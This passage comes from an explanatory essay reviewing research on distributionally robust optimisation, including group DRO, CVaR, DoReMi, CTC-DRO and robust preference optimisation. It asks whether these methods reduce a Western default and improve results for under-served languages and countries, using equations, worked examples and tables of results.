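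Sagawa and colleagues found a large difference of this kind when they trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Models tend to learn that words such as "never" signal a contradiction, so the researchers grouped the examples by the correct answer and by whether they contained such a word. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with average-loss training, 64.8% when they sampled all groups equally and 77.7% with group DRO (in each case with measures to limit overfitting). Average accuracy was only slightly lower with group DRO, at 81.4% compared with 82.8% for average-loss training.

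The table's last row answers an objection to using the raw loss. Because members of the minority disagree, even a model trained only on their text would have a loss of 0.61. Plain group DRO makes no allowance for this. In a bad case, a language whose text is mostly noise could dominate training, with tiny gains for its speakers and large losses for everyone else. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, therefore recommend subtracting a baseline from each group's loss:

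$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big(L_g(\theta) - r_g\big)$$

where $r_g$ is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when a developer trains it for that group alone. In the example, $r_g$ is 0 for the majority and 0.61 for the minority, and the solution leaves each of them 0.35 above its baseline. The minority's total loss is higher than under plain group DRO. Which result is fairer is not a mathematical question, and Słowik and Bottou say that choosing the baselines amounts to deciding which differences between groups are acceptable.

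The baseline is also a limit, since no form of DRO can perform better on a group than the best model trained for that group alone. Słowik and Bottou advise developers to train those dedicated models first. If their best Amharic model is still poor, developers should find out why, and perhaps collect better data, before trying DRO.

There is some disagreement about whether DRO can do anything that fixed weights can't. When the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution, although finding those weights means solving the DRO problem anyway. For non-convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues construct a case in which the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou show that the usual DRO algorithms can't find solutions of that kind either. They conclude that running one of these algorithms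 is, for practical purposes, the same as ordinary training on a well-chosen data mix, which would make group DRO mainly a way of finding that mix.

### Limiting how far the worst case can go

Group DRO lets the worst case put all its weight on one group, however tiny or strange. A measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme. It is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, apply it to the topics in a collection of text. A topic with a share $\pi_z$ of the text can have a weight of at most

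$$q_z \le \frac{\pi_z}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is average-loss training, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches group DRO. In the original 95/5 example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 caps the minority's weight at 0.25. The best probability for A is then 0.75, with losses of 0.29 for the majority and 1.39 for the minority. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the cap to 0.5 and gives the same solution as group DRO.

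In each round, the algorithm ranks the topics by average loss and, starting from the highest, gives each one its maximum weight until the weights add up to 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the text, with losses of 60, 40 and 30. The smallest topic gets a weight of 0.5, the next gets the remaining 0.5 and the largest gets nothing. Sagawa and colleagues found that choosing the worst topics outright in this way could be unstable, so their own algorithm changes the weights gradually.

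Oren and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 sentences from restaurant reviews, to which they added varying amounts of news. A small language model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding nine times as much news raised this to 43, although the number of reviews stayed the same. Topic CVaR lowered it by 5.5 points without labels identifying which sentences were reviews. A separate program had sorted the sentences into ten topics by their vocabulary.

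This harm from extra majority text contrasts with Foroutan and colleagues' finding that added English did not hurt other languages. The results may differ because a text's language shows which group it belongs to, while the opening words of an English sentence often don't show whether it comes from a review or a news story.

Grouping sentences by topic and subtracting a baseline for each topic were both essential. When Oren and colleagues removed the topics, so that the worst case could be any fifth of the sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled and resembled no real use. They estimated the baselines with a simple model of word pairs. Without them, training focused almost entirely on news, which is inherently harder to predict than reviews.

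### Training without group labels

Companies often don't know where their users come from or what groups they belong to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a version of DRO that needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group. Their set contains every distribution $Q$ that is close enough to the training distribution $P$:

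$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\left(\frac{Q}{P}-1\right)^2\right] \le \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

The left-hand side, called the chi-squared divergence, measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the data. The limit is loose enough that the set includes each group's distribution. The worst loss over the set is therefore at least as high as any group's loss, so reducing it limits every group's loss, even though nobody has identified the groups.

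In practice, the method chooses a threshold $\eta$, ignores every example whose loss is below it and squares the excess of the rest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max\big(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta,\; 0\big)^2\Big]$$

With a threshold of 0.5, this method gives A a probability of 0.59 in the 95/5 example, close to the robust solution. It works there because the high-loss examples are exactly the minority's. In real text, high-loss examples also include errors and nonsense, which the method can't tell apart from minority examples. The bound is also loose if a well-served group contains a few very hard examples.

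Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly worried about a feedback loop in which people stop using a system that serves them badly, which leaves less data from their group and makes the next version worse for them. Something similar could happen to other languages if users like those in Cohere's survey keep switching to English.

To test their method, the researchers had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets in African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete keyboard, and used their feedback to simulate repeated retraining. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with DRO and 3.7 with average-loss training, and 85% of workers were willing to keep using the system, compared with 70%. For the Standard American English tweets, both figures were slightly lower with DRO. The language models were very simple, and the researchers assigned tweets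 without regard to how the workers wrote, so this is only weak evidence about how speakers of each dialect would react.

Another way to do without labels is to form groups from the model's own results. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and re-sorted them as it improved. They applied group DRO's weights during reinforcement learning of three Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The share of problems a model could solve within eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with the standard method. But difficulty is a poor stand-in for culture, because sorting everyday questions this way might put badly worded ones in the same group as questions about Chad.

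### From robust training to data proportions

DoReMi uses group DRO to decide how much data to draw from each source, and then discards the model that it trained to find out. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some starting mix of the data.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. In place of a source's loss, use its excess loss, which is the amount by which the proxy's loss is above the reference model's. For each token, count a negative excess as zero.
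3. Average each source's weight over all the rounds of this training.
4. Use the averages as sampling proportions for the full-size model, and train that model in the ordinary way.

A high excess loss means that a small model can learn the text but the proxy hasn't yet. The excess is low for text that the proxy has already learned. It is also low for text that is too unpredictable to learn, because both models do badly on it.

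Xie and colleagues' main experiment used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Using two small models of 280 million parameters each, DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mix was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average across five tests than one trained on the Pile's own mix. It also matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models added only 8% to the computation.

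Perplexity improved on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk. The researchers suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, which leaves room for more of the text in between. Rebalancing can improve results for some groups without harming others, at least when the groups are sources that can help one another.

DoReMi also directly compares weighting and sampling. The proxy trains on equal amounts of every source, with weights on the losses, while the final model trains without weights on data resampled in the proportions the proxy produced. At 1 billion parameters, the average loss across the sources was 1.87 for ordinary training, 2.02 for the proxy and 1.83 for a model of the same size trained on the resampled data. The proxy was worse than the ordinary model, but its proportions were better than the original ones, so in this case at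 least, DRO was more useful for choosing a sample than for training the final model.

Later work supports DoReMi's benefit but raises doubts about the stability of its weights. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, found that DoReMi improved both perplexity and accuracy on a general knowledge test over default proportions, using models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. *Aioli* (2024) shows that two other methods for mixing data, Skill-It and DoGE, use the same kind of exponential update as DoReMi. But *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply during training and take a long time to settle. Xie and colleagues' own results also changed with the size of the proxy, and a different collection of web pages got the largest increase when the proxy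 had 1 billion parameters.

Using DoReMi against the Western default would require a careful choice of reference model. Suppose the reference was trained on the original 95/5 text, so its losses are 0.05 for the majority and 3.00 for the minority. A proxy that also gives A a probability of 0.95 has no excess loss on either group, and any other probability would give one of them a positive excess. The solution therefore reproduces the original bias, because the method treats the minority's loss of 3.00 as unavoidable. Słowik and Bottou prove more generally that any solution of ordinary training, on any mix of the groups, is also a DRO solution if its own losses serve as the baselines.

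The result would instead be 0.5 if the reference model were trained on equal amounts of text from both groups, or if each group had its own reference model. Xie and colleagues started from equal shares in a second experiment, but their groups were kinds of text, such as news, books and conversations, not countries.

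## Has distributionally robust optimisation helped under-served languages and countries?

Modified forms of DRO have improved results for some under-served languages. Plain group DRO has often done worse than simple resampling, and in speech recognition it sometimes worsened results for the language it was meant to help. There is much less evidence about countries, and it comes from small models.

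### Translation

In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) trained single models to translate between English and several other languages, treating each language as a group. Existing forms of DRO did worse than ordinary training with well-chosen sampling proportions. The researchers attribute this to both the objective and how the algorithm trains the model.

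The objective is flawed because it depends only on the highest loss. Suppose model A has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three languages, while model B has a loss of 1.0 on each. Group DRO ranks B above A because B's highest loss is lower, although A is far better for two of the languages and only slightly worse for the third.

Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the weights close to the languages' shares of the data. If language $i$ has a share $p_i$ and a weight $q_i$, the weights must satisfy

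$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)^2 \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ sets how far they can move. As long as no weight would fall below zero, the worst case is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses across languages. With equal shares and a $\rho$ of 0.1, that is 0.64 for A and 1.0 for B, so the method prefers A.

The algorithm multiplies each loss by a changing weight, which also changes the size of each adjustment to the model. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are sensitive to this. Zhou and colleagues instead use the worst-case weights as sampling proportions. For each pass through the data, they draw a new training set in those proportions, train on it in the ordinary way and recalculate the weights. They also subtract the loss of a baseline model, trained without DRO, from each language's loss.

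One test used about 5 million sentence pairs, 50% of them in German, 36% in French, 10% in Tamil and 4% in Turkish. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

| Training method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 23.82 | 33.09 | 9.28 | 13.29 | 19.87 |
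| Temperature sampling, exponent 0.2 | 22.67 | 32.36 | 10.04 | 16.09 | 20.29 |
| Nearly equal sampling, exponent 0.01 | 22.02 | 31.65 | 10.41 | 16.44 | 20.13 |
| Plain group DRO | 20.81 | 29.43 | 10.29 | 15.52 | 19.01 |
| Modified DRO | 23.45 | 33.16 | 10.73 | 15.53 | 20.72 |

Plain group DRO improved results on Tamil and Turkish compared with sampling in natural proportions, but nearly equal sampling beat it on all four languages. The same was true for translation into English. Plain group DRO used the baselines here, so subtracting a baseline was not enough to make it match nearly equal sampling.

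The modified method had the best average in both directions, but it beat the best sampling method by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. For Turkish, the language with the least data, nearly equal sampling still worked best in both directions.

The modified method also had the best averages on two sets of eight languages from TED talks, but the choice of baseline mattered a lot there. When translating from English on one of these sets, training on natural proportions scored 21.46. DRO scored 22.21 with baselines from a model trained on natural proportions, and 21.37 with baselines from a model trained with nearly equal sampling. Zhou and colleagues think the second model had memorised the few thousand sentences available in the smallest languages, which made its losses on them unrealistically low and caused DRO to keep giving these languages too much weight.

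DRO also did not always favour the languages with the least data. Korean made up 36% of one TED set, the largest share, but DRO gave it extra weight throughout training because its loss stayed high. The researchers attribute this to how different Korean is from English. Hindi made up only 3%, yet its loss fell quickly and so did its weight. If a developer used DRO to help countries with little text, it might likewise give the extra weight to other countries.

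### Creoles

Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *On Language Models for Creoles*, found that DRO did not help with Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Haitian Creole. They trained BERT further on text in each creole and tested how often it could predict a hidden word. For DRO, they grouped sentences by the other languages a program detected in them, such as English and Malay in Singlish. As controls, they also ran DRO with random groups and with all the sentences in one group.

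| Training method | Nigerian Pidgin | Singlish | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.72% | 53.80% | 73.15% |
| DRO, groups by detected languages | 63.58% | 44.73% | 56.94% |
| DRO, random groups | 63.72% | 45.73% | 57.65% |
| DRO, one group | 64.28% | 45.34% | 58.16% |

Lent and colleagues suggest that DRO had little to offer because creoles are relatively stable, with no more variation between kinds of text than English has. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because DRO scored 8 to 15 points lower than ordinary training even in the control with one group. A single group always has a weight of 1, so the two methods should have been identical. Grouping by language lowered scores by at most another 1.2 points, so most of the gap must come from some other difference in how the researchers ran the two kinds of training.

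The study also measured accuracy over all the test sentences, although DRO is meant to improve results for the worst-performing group. On two practical tasks, tagging parts of speech and finding names, the differences between the models were small. The study is weak evidence against DRO.

### When losses are not comparable

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse service. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, show what happens in speech recognition when this is false. Their models convert speech to text using a standard loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For a recording $X$ divided into $D$ short steps, it is

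$$L = -\ln \sum_{Z}\prod_{d=1}^{D} p(z_d \mid X)$$

where each $Z$ is one way of lining up the correct transcript with the recording, and $z_d$ is the symbol it assigns to step $d$. A longer recording has more probabilities to multiply together, so its loss is usually higher even if the transcript is just as good.

For example, suppose that only one alignment matters and the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.99 at every step. The loss is then about 1 for a recording of 100 steps and about 5 for one of 500. Suppose also that one language has only the short recordings and another only the long ones. If the losses stayed the same, ten rounds of group DRO with a step size of 0.1 would give the language with long recordings more than 50 times the weight of the other, even though the model is equally good at both.

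In the experiments, group DRO similarly gave Spanish a large weight because it had many long recordings, although it was one of the languages that the models transcribed best. Languages also differ in how much of their loss training cannot remove, because of their sounds or the quality of the recordings. If one language's loss always stays the highest, its weight keeps growing until the others have almost none.

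In principle, developers could subtract a baseline for each language, as Słowik and Bottou recommend. Bartelds and colleagues judged this too expensive or unreliable for speech, and simply dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not work either. Their method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes:

- Each batch contains recordings in one language with a total length of about 50 seconds. The method adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, so every language's figure covers about the same amount of speech.
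- A language's weight grows more slowly when it is already large. Where group DRO multiplies the weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, CTC-DRO multiplies it by

$$e^{\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}$$

and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, as before. With a very large $\alpha$, this behaves like group DRO. With a smaller one, the weights settle where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to the loss. If two languages had constant losses of 3 and 2, group DRO would eventually put all the weight on the language with the loss of 3. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the weights would settle at 0.7 and 0.3.

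This smoothing limits the damage from misleading losses, though it doesn't identify which ones they are. It also means CTC-DRO no longer strictly minimises the worst-group loss.

The researchers trained two existing speech models, XLS-R and MMS, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of recordings per language. The table shows the results for XLS-R. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong characters for the worst-performing language, followed by the average for all six. Extra characters count as errors, so the figure can exceed 100%.

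| Worst language after ordinary training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 64.9, 25.2 | 78.4, 30.0 | 57.6, 22.5 |
| Cantonese | 68.8, 19.0 | 58.8, 21.6 | 45.0, 15.8 |
| Khmer | 33.2, 17.0 | 38.0, 25.1 | 32.2, 17.7 |
| Urdu | 29.7, 14.6 | 25.6, 18.6 | 24.2, 13.7 |
| Japanese | 114.8, 29.9 | 92.9, 36.8 | 71.5, 23.8 |

Bartelds and colleagues also repeated the tests on two of the sets, this time with more data for some languages than for others, making 14 comparisons in total across the two models. Group DRO increased the worst-performing language's error in seven of them and the average error in all 14. In the worst case, the error for Cantonese rose from 66.9% to 105.4%. CTC-DRO reduced the worst-performing language's error in all 14 comparisons and the average error in 13.

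The matched lengths and the smoothing were both necessary. For XLS-R on the set that includes Japanese, the worst language's error was 71.5% with both, 115.2% without the matched lengths and 194.2% without the smoothing.

The comparison somewhat favours both forms of DRO, because the researchers kept the version of each DRO model that most improved the worst language on a separate development set, but for ordinary training they kept the version with the lowest overall loss. Plain group DRO had this advantage and still failed half the time, which makes its failure more convincing. The development and test sets were small, with only ten minutes of recordings per language in each. CTC-DRO's benefit can't be due to correcting unequal amounts of data, because in most of the tests every language had an hour. With 18 languages, again with equal data, CTC-DRO reduced the worst language's error more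 modestly, by about 9% of its original level for both models.

Like the divided minority in the earlier example, a country whose people disagree can have a high loss even when the model has nothing left to learn about it, so comparing losses between countries could mislead. Summing the loss over whole answers would cause another problem, because some languages need more tokens than others to express the same thing.

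A more recent speech study also found that group DRO worked better when something held its weights back, although its groups were not languages. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, trained a model on unlabelled recordings in English, Spanish, French, German and Portuguese. The model learned by predicting codes for hidden stretches of audio. The codes came from four randomly generated codebooks, each of which was a group. The researchers subtracted a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for moving the weights away from equality. The worst-case weights are then

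$$z_g = \frac{e^{L_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}}$$

At one point in training, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 gave weights between 0.23 and 0.28. Without the penalty, the codebook with the highest loss had all the weight.

After further training on transcripts in each language, the average share of wrong words was 8.9% with equal weights, 9.1% with DRO and no penalty, and 8.4% with DRO and the best penalty. Portuguese, which had by far the least data, improved the most, from 18.9% with equal weights to 17.7%. But every codebook covered the same recordings in all five languages, so DRO never gave Portuguese extra weight. Its improvement suggests that better general training can help a language with little data, but does not show whether treating languages as groups would help.

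### Opinions in five countries

The closest test to the cultural problem uses survey answers from different countries. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined group DRO with direct preference optimisation. (The abbreviation of their method's name, GRPO, now usually refers to group relative policy optimisation, which is unrelated.) Group robust preference optimisation looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

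$$\min_\pi \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_g,\,y_+,\,y_-)\sim D_g}\big[-\ln\sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x_g)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x_g)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x_g)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x_g)}$$

Here $D_g$ is the preference data from group $g$, $y_+$ is the answer that the group preferred, $y_-$ is the one it rejected, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. If training doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, $h$ would be $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The function $\sigma$ turns $\beta h$, where $\beta$ is a constant, into a probability.

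The prompt $x_g$ includes the group's name. In the survey experiment, each prompt began with "Opinion of people in" and the country's name, followed by the question and the lettered options. The same model can therefore learn different answers for different countries.

The experiment used GlobalOpinionQA and Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model to give each country's most common answer. They then trained it to prefer that answer over a randomly chosen alternative. For this second stage they replaced the logarithmic loss with $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, which has a definite target for $h$ and should therefore reduce overfitting.

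They compared the robust version with the same training without group weights, over five runs. The robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and the countries' losses were closer together. Two of the five countries had started with lower accuracy than the others, and the algorithm raised their weights, as intended. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these two were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so this may be another case, like Korean in translation, where the group with the most data was among the worst served.

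This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the Western default. All five countries are outside the West, so the experiment could not show whether DRO reduces the influence of a Western majority. Every prompt named the country, so it also could not show which country the model defaults to when the prompt names none. When the prompt names the country, group DRO makes a difference only if the model is still learning or is too small. That may be true of a model with 2 billion parameters and a few hundred questions per country, but not of a much larger one.

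The training data also left out disagreement within each country. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01, which makes the target for $h$ 50. Reaching that target would multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $e^{50}$, so the model would almost always give the most common answer, even if only 40% of people in the country had chosen it. Czolgowski and Iyasele's extra training of Bielik had the same weakness.

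The experiment did not include equal sampling, the method that beat plain group DRO in translation. Ramesh and colleagues did make a similar comparison in simulations with two artificial groups, where one alternative weighted each example by the inverse of its group's size. This did almost as well as group DRO when the groups differed only in size. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, group DRO usually had a clear advantage in worst-group loss. In some versions of the simulation, however, the squared-loss form they used for the survey questions overfitted and chose worse answers for the worst-served group than ordinary training did.

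### Preferences that change after training

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply DRO to preferences without using group labels in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They point out that preferences differ between places and cultures, and that a model trained on one population's judgements may serve another badly. Their two methods protect against poor performance under any distribution of preferences close enough to that of the training data.

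One of them, KLDPO, gives the training pair $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight proportional to

$$e^{(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights respond. At a $\tau$ of 0.005, which the researchers used for two of their larger models, a pair whose loss is only 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. The other method, WDPO, adds a penalty when small changes to an example would change its loss a lot. Like Hashimoto and colleagues' method, neither can tell a minority's preference from a mistake.

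None of the main experiments involved regions or countries. In one, the researchers trained GPT-2, a very old model, on artificial preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary training did well when the test preferences resembled the training ones but got worse as they moved towards anger, while both robust methods stayed stable. In another, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to satisfy pairs of goals, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested it on others, such as honesty. The robust methods did better here too. So the methods can cope with some changes in what people reward, but Nigerian and American preferences may differ in more complex ways than preferences for fear and anger do.

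The third set of experiments tested general abilities. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, KLDPO raised the score on an instruction-following test from 62% to 75%, and on difficult mathematics from 3% to 22%. Part of this improvement may be due to a weak comparison. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same model with ordinary direct preference optimisation and got 75.4% and 19.5%. Their training set-up was different, but the results suggest that ordinary training can come close to KLDPO's scores.

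Jian and Yang also tested group weighting by itself, in a form that includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case. They used a program to sort emotional texts into six groups, trained small models on artificial preferences, and changed the groups' proportions in the test. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, accuracy on the worst group was 76.2% with ordinary training and 76.8% with group weighting. For Llama 3.2 1B, it was 83.4% with both. Adding protection against changed prompts and unreliable preferences raised the Qwen model's figure to 81.7%, so most of the gain came from these additions, not the group weights. The groups were clusters of similar texts, so preferences might not differ between them the way they do between countries.

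### Stereotypes

In *Robust Debias* (2026), Gandhi, Singh and Hegde used DRO to reduce stereotypes about gender, race and religion in BERT and three related models. Their method forms groups automatically from the model's internal representations, gives more weight to kinds of bias that are rare in the data, and trains on the highest losses in each group. The main test measured how often a model preferred a stereotypical completion of a passage to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference.

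With the smallest training set, BERT scored 59.15% after ordinary training, 59.75% after plain group DRO and 52.25% after the new method. Plain group DRO did help another model, RoBERTa, lowering its score from 65.13% to 58.61%. An existing form of DRO that also creates its own groups lowered BERT's score to 53.32%, about one point above the new method's result. The researchers trained each model only once per method, so that difference could easily be chance. Reducing stereotypes is also a different task from giving local answers, since a model with no preference between stereotypes and their opposites could still tell someone in Spain to call 911.

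### The missing test

None of these studies used group DRO on a current large model and then measured its Western default. The case for using it this way therefore rests on an imperfect analogy, mainly with translation and speech recognition. A translation model is given the language it has to produce, and a speech model can identify the spoken language from the audio. The main difficulty in those tasks is dividing the model's capacity and training time among languages. The Western default is different because the prompt often doesn't show where the user is, and group DRO can't supply that information.

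A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could tune copies of one base model on questions and answers from many countries, leaving the country out of some prompts. Each copy would use a different method: natural proportions, equal sampling, plain group DRO, or a version of group DRO with baselines or smoothed weights. Researchers could then ask each copy LocQA's questions without naming a country, and report the results for every country, including the United States. The test would need the equal-sampling copy because in translation this much simpler method beat plain group DRO on every language.

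## When do resampling and reweighting fail?

Some problems affect both resampling and DRO. Most of the evidence for them comes from classifiers, which sort images or sentences into a few categories. Apart from some recent tests on Llama and similar models, the systems studied are far smaller than the strongest language models of late 2026 and perform much simpler tasks.

### Models that fit every example

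Giving a group more weight makes its errors count more in training. The weights stop mattering once the model makes no errors on the training data. A model with enough parameters can reach that point by memorising every example, which minimises both the average and worst-group loss on that data. It may still do badly on new examples from small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues saw this in three classifiers. The first told waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in its training data appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed one on land. The second detected blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third was the BERT model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99% accuracy on every group's training examples. The table shows accuracy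 on new examples from the worst-served group.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO helped most when the researchers stopped training before the model had memorised every training example. A strong penalty on large parameters also worked for the image models, but not for BERT. Neither measure was enough with ordinary training, where models that could no longer fit every example lost accuracy on the rare groups.

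The models still overfitted small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty, the bird classifier's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on training photographs for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

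Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the weights stop mattering. For a linear model with squared loss, each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta_t\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

where $q_i$ is the weight on example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step adds some multiple of each training input $x_i$ to the parameters. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one setting that training can reach in this way fits every example. The weights change the route to that setting but not the setting itself. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, equal group weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

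The result also holds for very wide neural networks, and adding a mild penalty on the parameters provably doesn't help. If the training loss can still fall below a small value $\epsilon$, the model's predictions differ from those of average-loss training by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. But the theory assumes that training continues indefinitely, and real networks may not behave like very wide ones.

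Pretraining a language model is usually far from this situation. Many different words can follow the same opening, so the loss can't reach zero. In the 95/5 example, answers A and B follow identical prompts. No model of any size can fit both, so the weights still have an effect. A model that is trained on most of its text only once also has little chance to memorise it.

These methods are meant to help small groups, but giving those groups more of the training usually means repeating their text. *XDoGE* (2025) describes a method for choosing how much to train on each of several languages, including Catalan, Spanish and Basque. It reports a slight decline after 60,000 to 80,000 steps of further training a model with 2 billion parameters, though the chosen weights delayed the decline compared with equal weights. Instruction and preference tuning are closer to the classifier experiments because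 they can use very little data. Bielik's extra training used only 1,180 examples, which a model could memorise in a few passes.

Resampling and reweighting can overfit at different speeds, even when they give a language the same total weight. Suppose a language makes up 1% of the text and training uses batches of 100 examples. Multiplying the language's loss by 99 gives it half of the total weight, but about 37% of batches will contain none of its text. Sampling the language half of the time instead puts about 50 of its examples in every batch. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this steadier signal helps the model learn faster but also makes it more likely to overfit. The paper's method, Cooldown, samples small languages very often at first and less often later. It performed about as well as existing reweighting methods and required little extra computation.

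In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that both approaches could lose their benefit in long training runs. They balanced the categories the model had to predict, such as blond and not blond, rather than the groups. On hair colour and toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy fell to about what it was without balancing. Discarding some examples from the larger category first, so that those from the smaller one needed less repetition, reduced the problem. This combination worked best on bird classification and toxic comments, but on hair colour it was better to discard data until the categories were equal.

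### Errors that look like a badly served group

DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses, and mislabelled examples usually have high losses. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters on 5,049 records from a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, using two forms of DRO that need no group labels, CVaR and the chi-squared method of Hashimoto and colleagues. Both were less accurate than ordinary training and fluctuated sharply.

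The researchers then removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, and DRO became stable and accurate. This doesn't prove that errors in the data had caused DRO's problems, since some of the removed records may have been correct but unusual. More convincingly, when they reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training did only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO did much worse.

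Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is bad:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P + \epsilon\,\tilde{P}$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde{P}$ can be anything. For each batch, the method takes three steps:

1. Compute the loss on every example.
2. Discard the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
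3. Apply DRO to the rest.

With 100 examples, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 and CVaR on the worst fifth, training skips the two examples with the highest losses and uses roughly the next 20. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
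| Hair colour | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved both forms of DRO on every task, although some of the gains are within the margin of error. But on the hair colour task, average accuracy was lower with chi-squared DORO (82.2%) than with ordinary training (95.0%).

Text from cultural minorities can look exactly like bad data. In the 95/5 example, average-loss training leaves the minority's examples with the highest losses. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 would discard all of them, and the model would learn to answer A every time. DORO's guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be at least as large as the true share of bad data. If 5% of a web collection is garbled and a country supplies 0.1% of the collection, an $\epsilon$ large enough to remove the garbled text could easily remove the country's text too.

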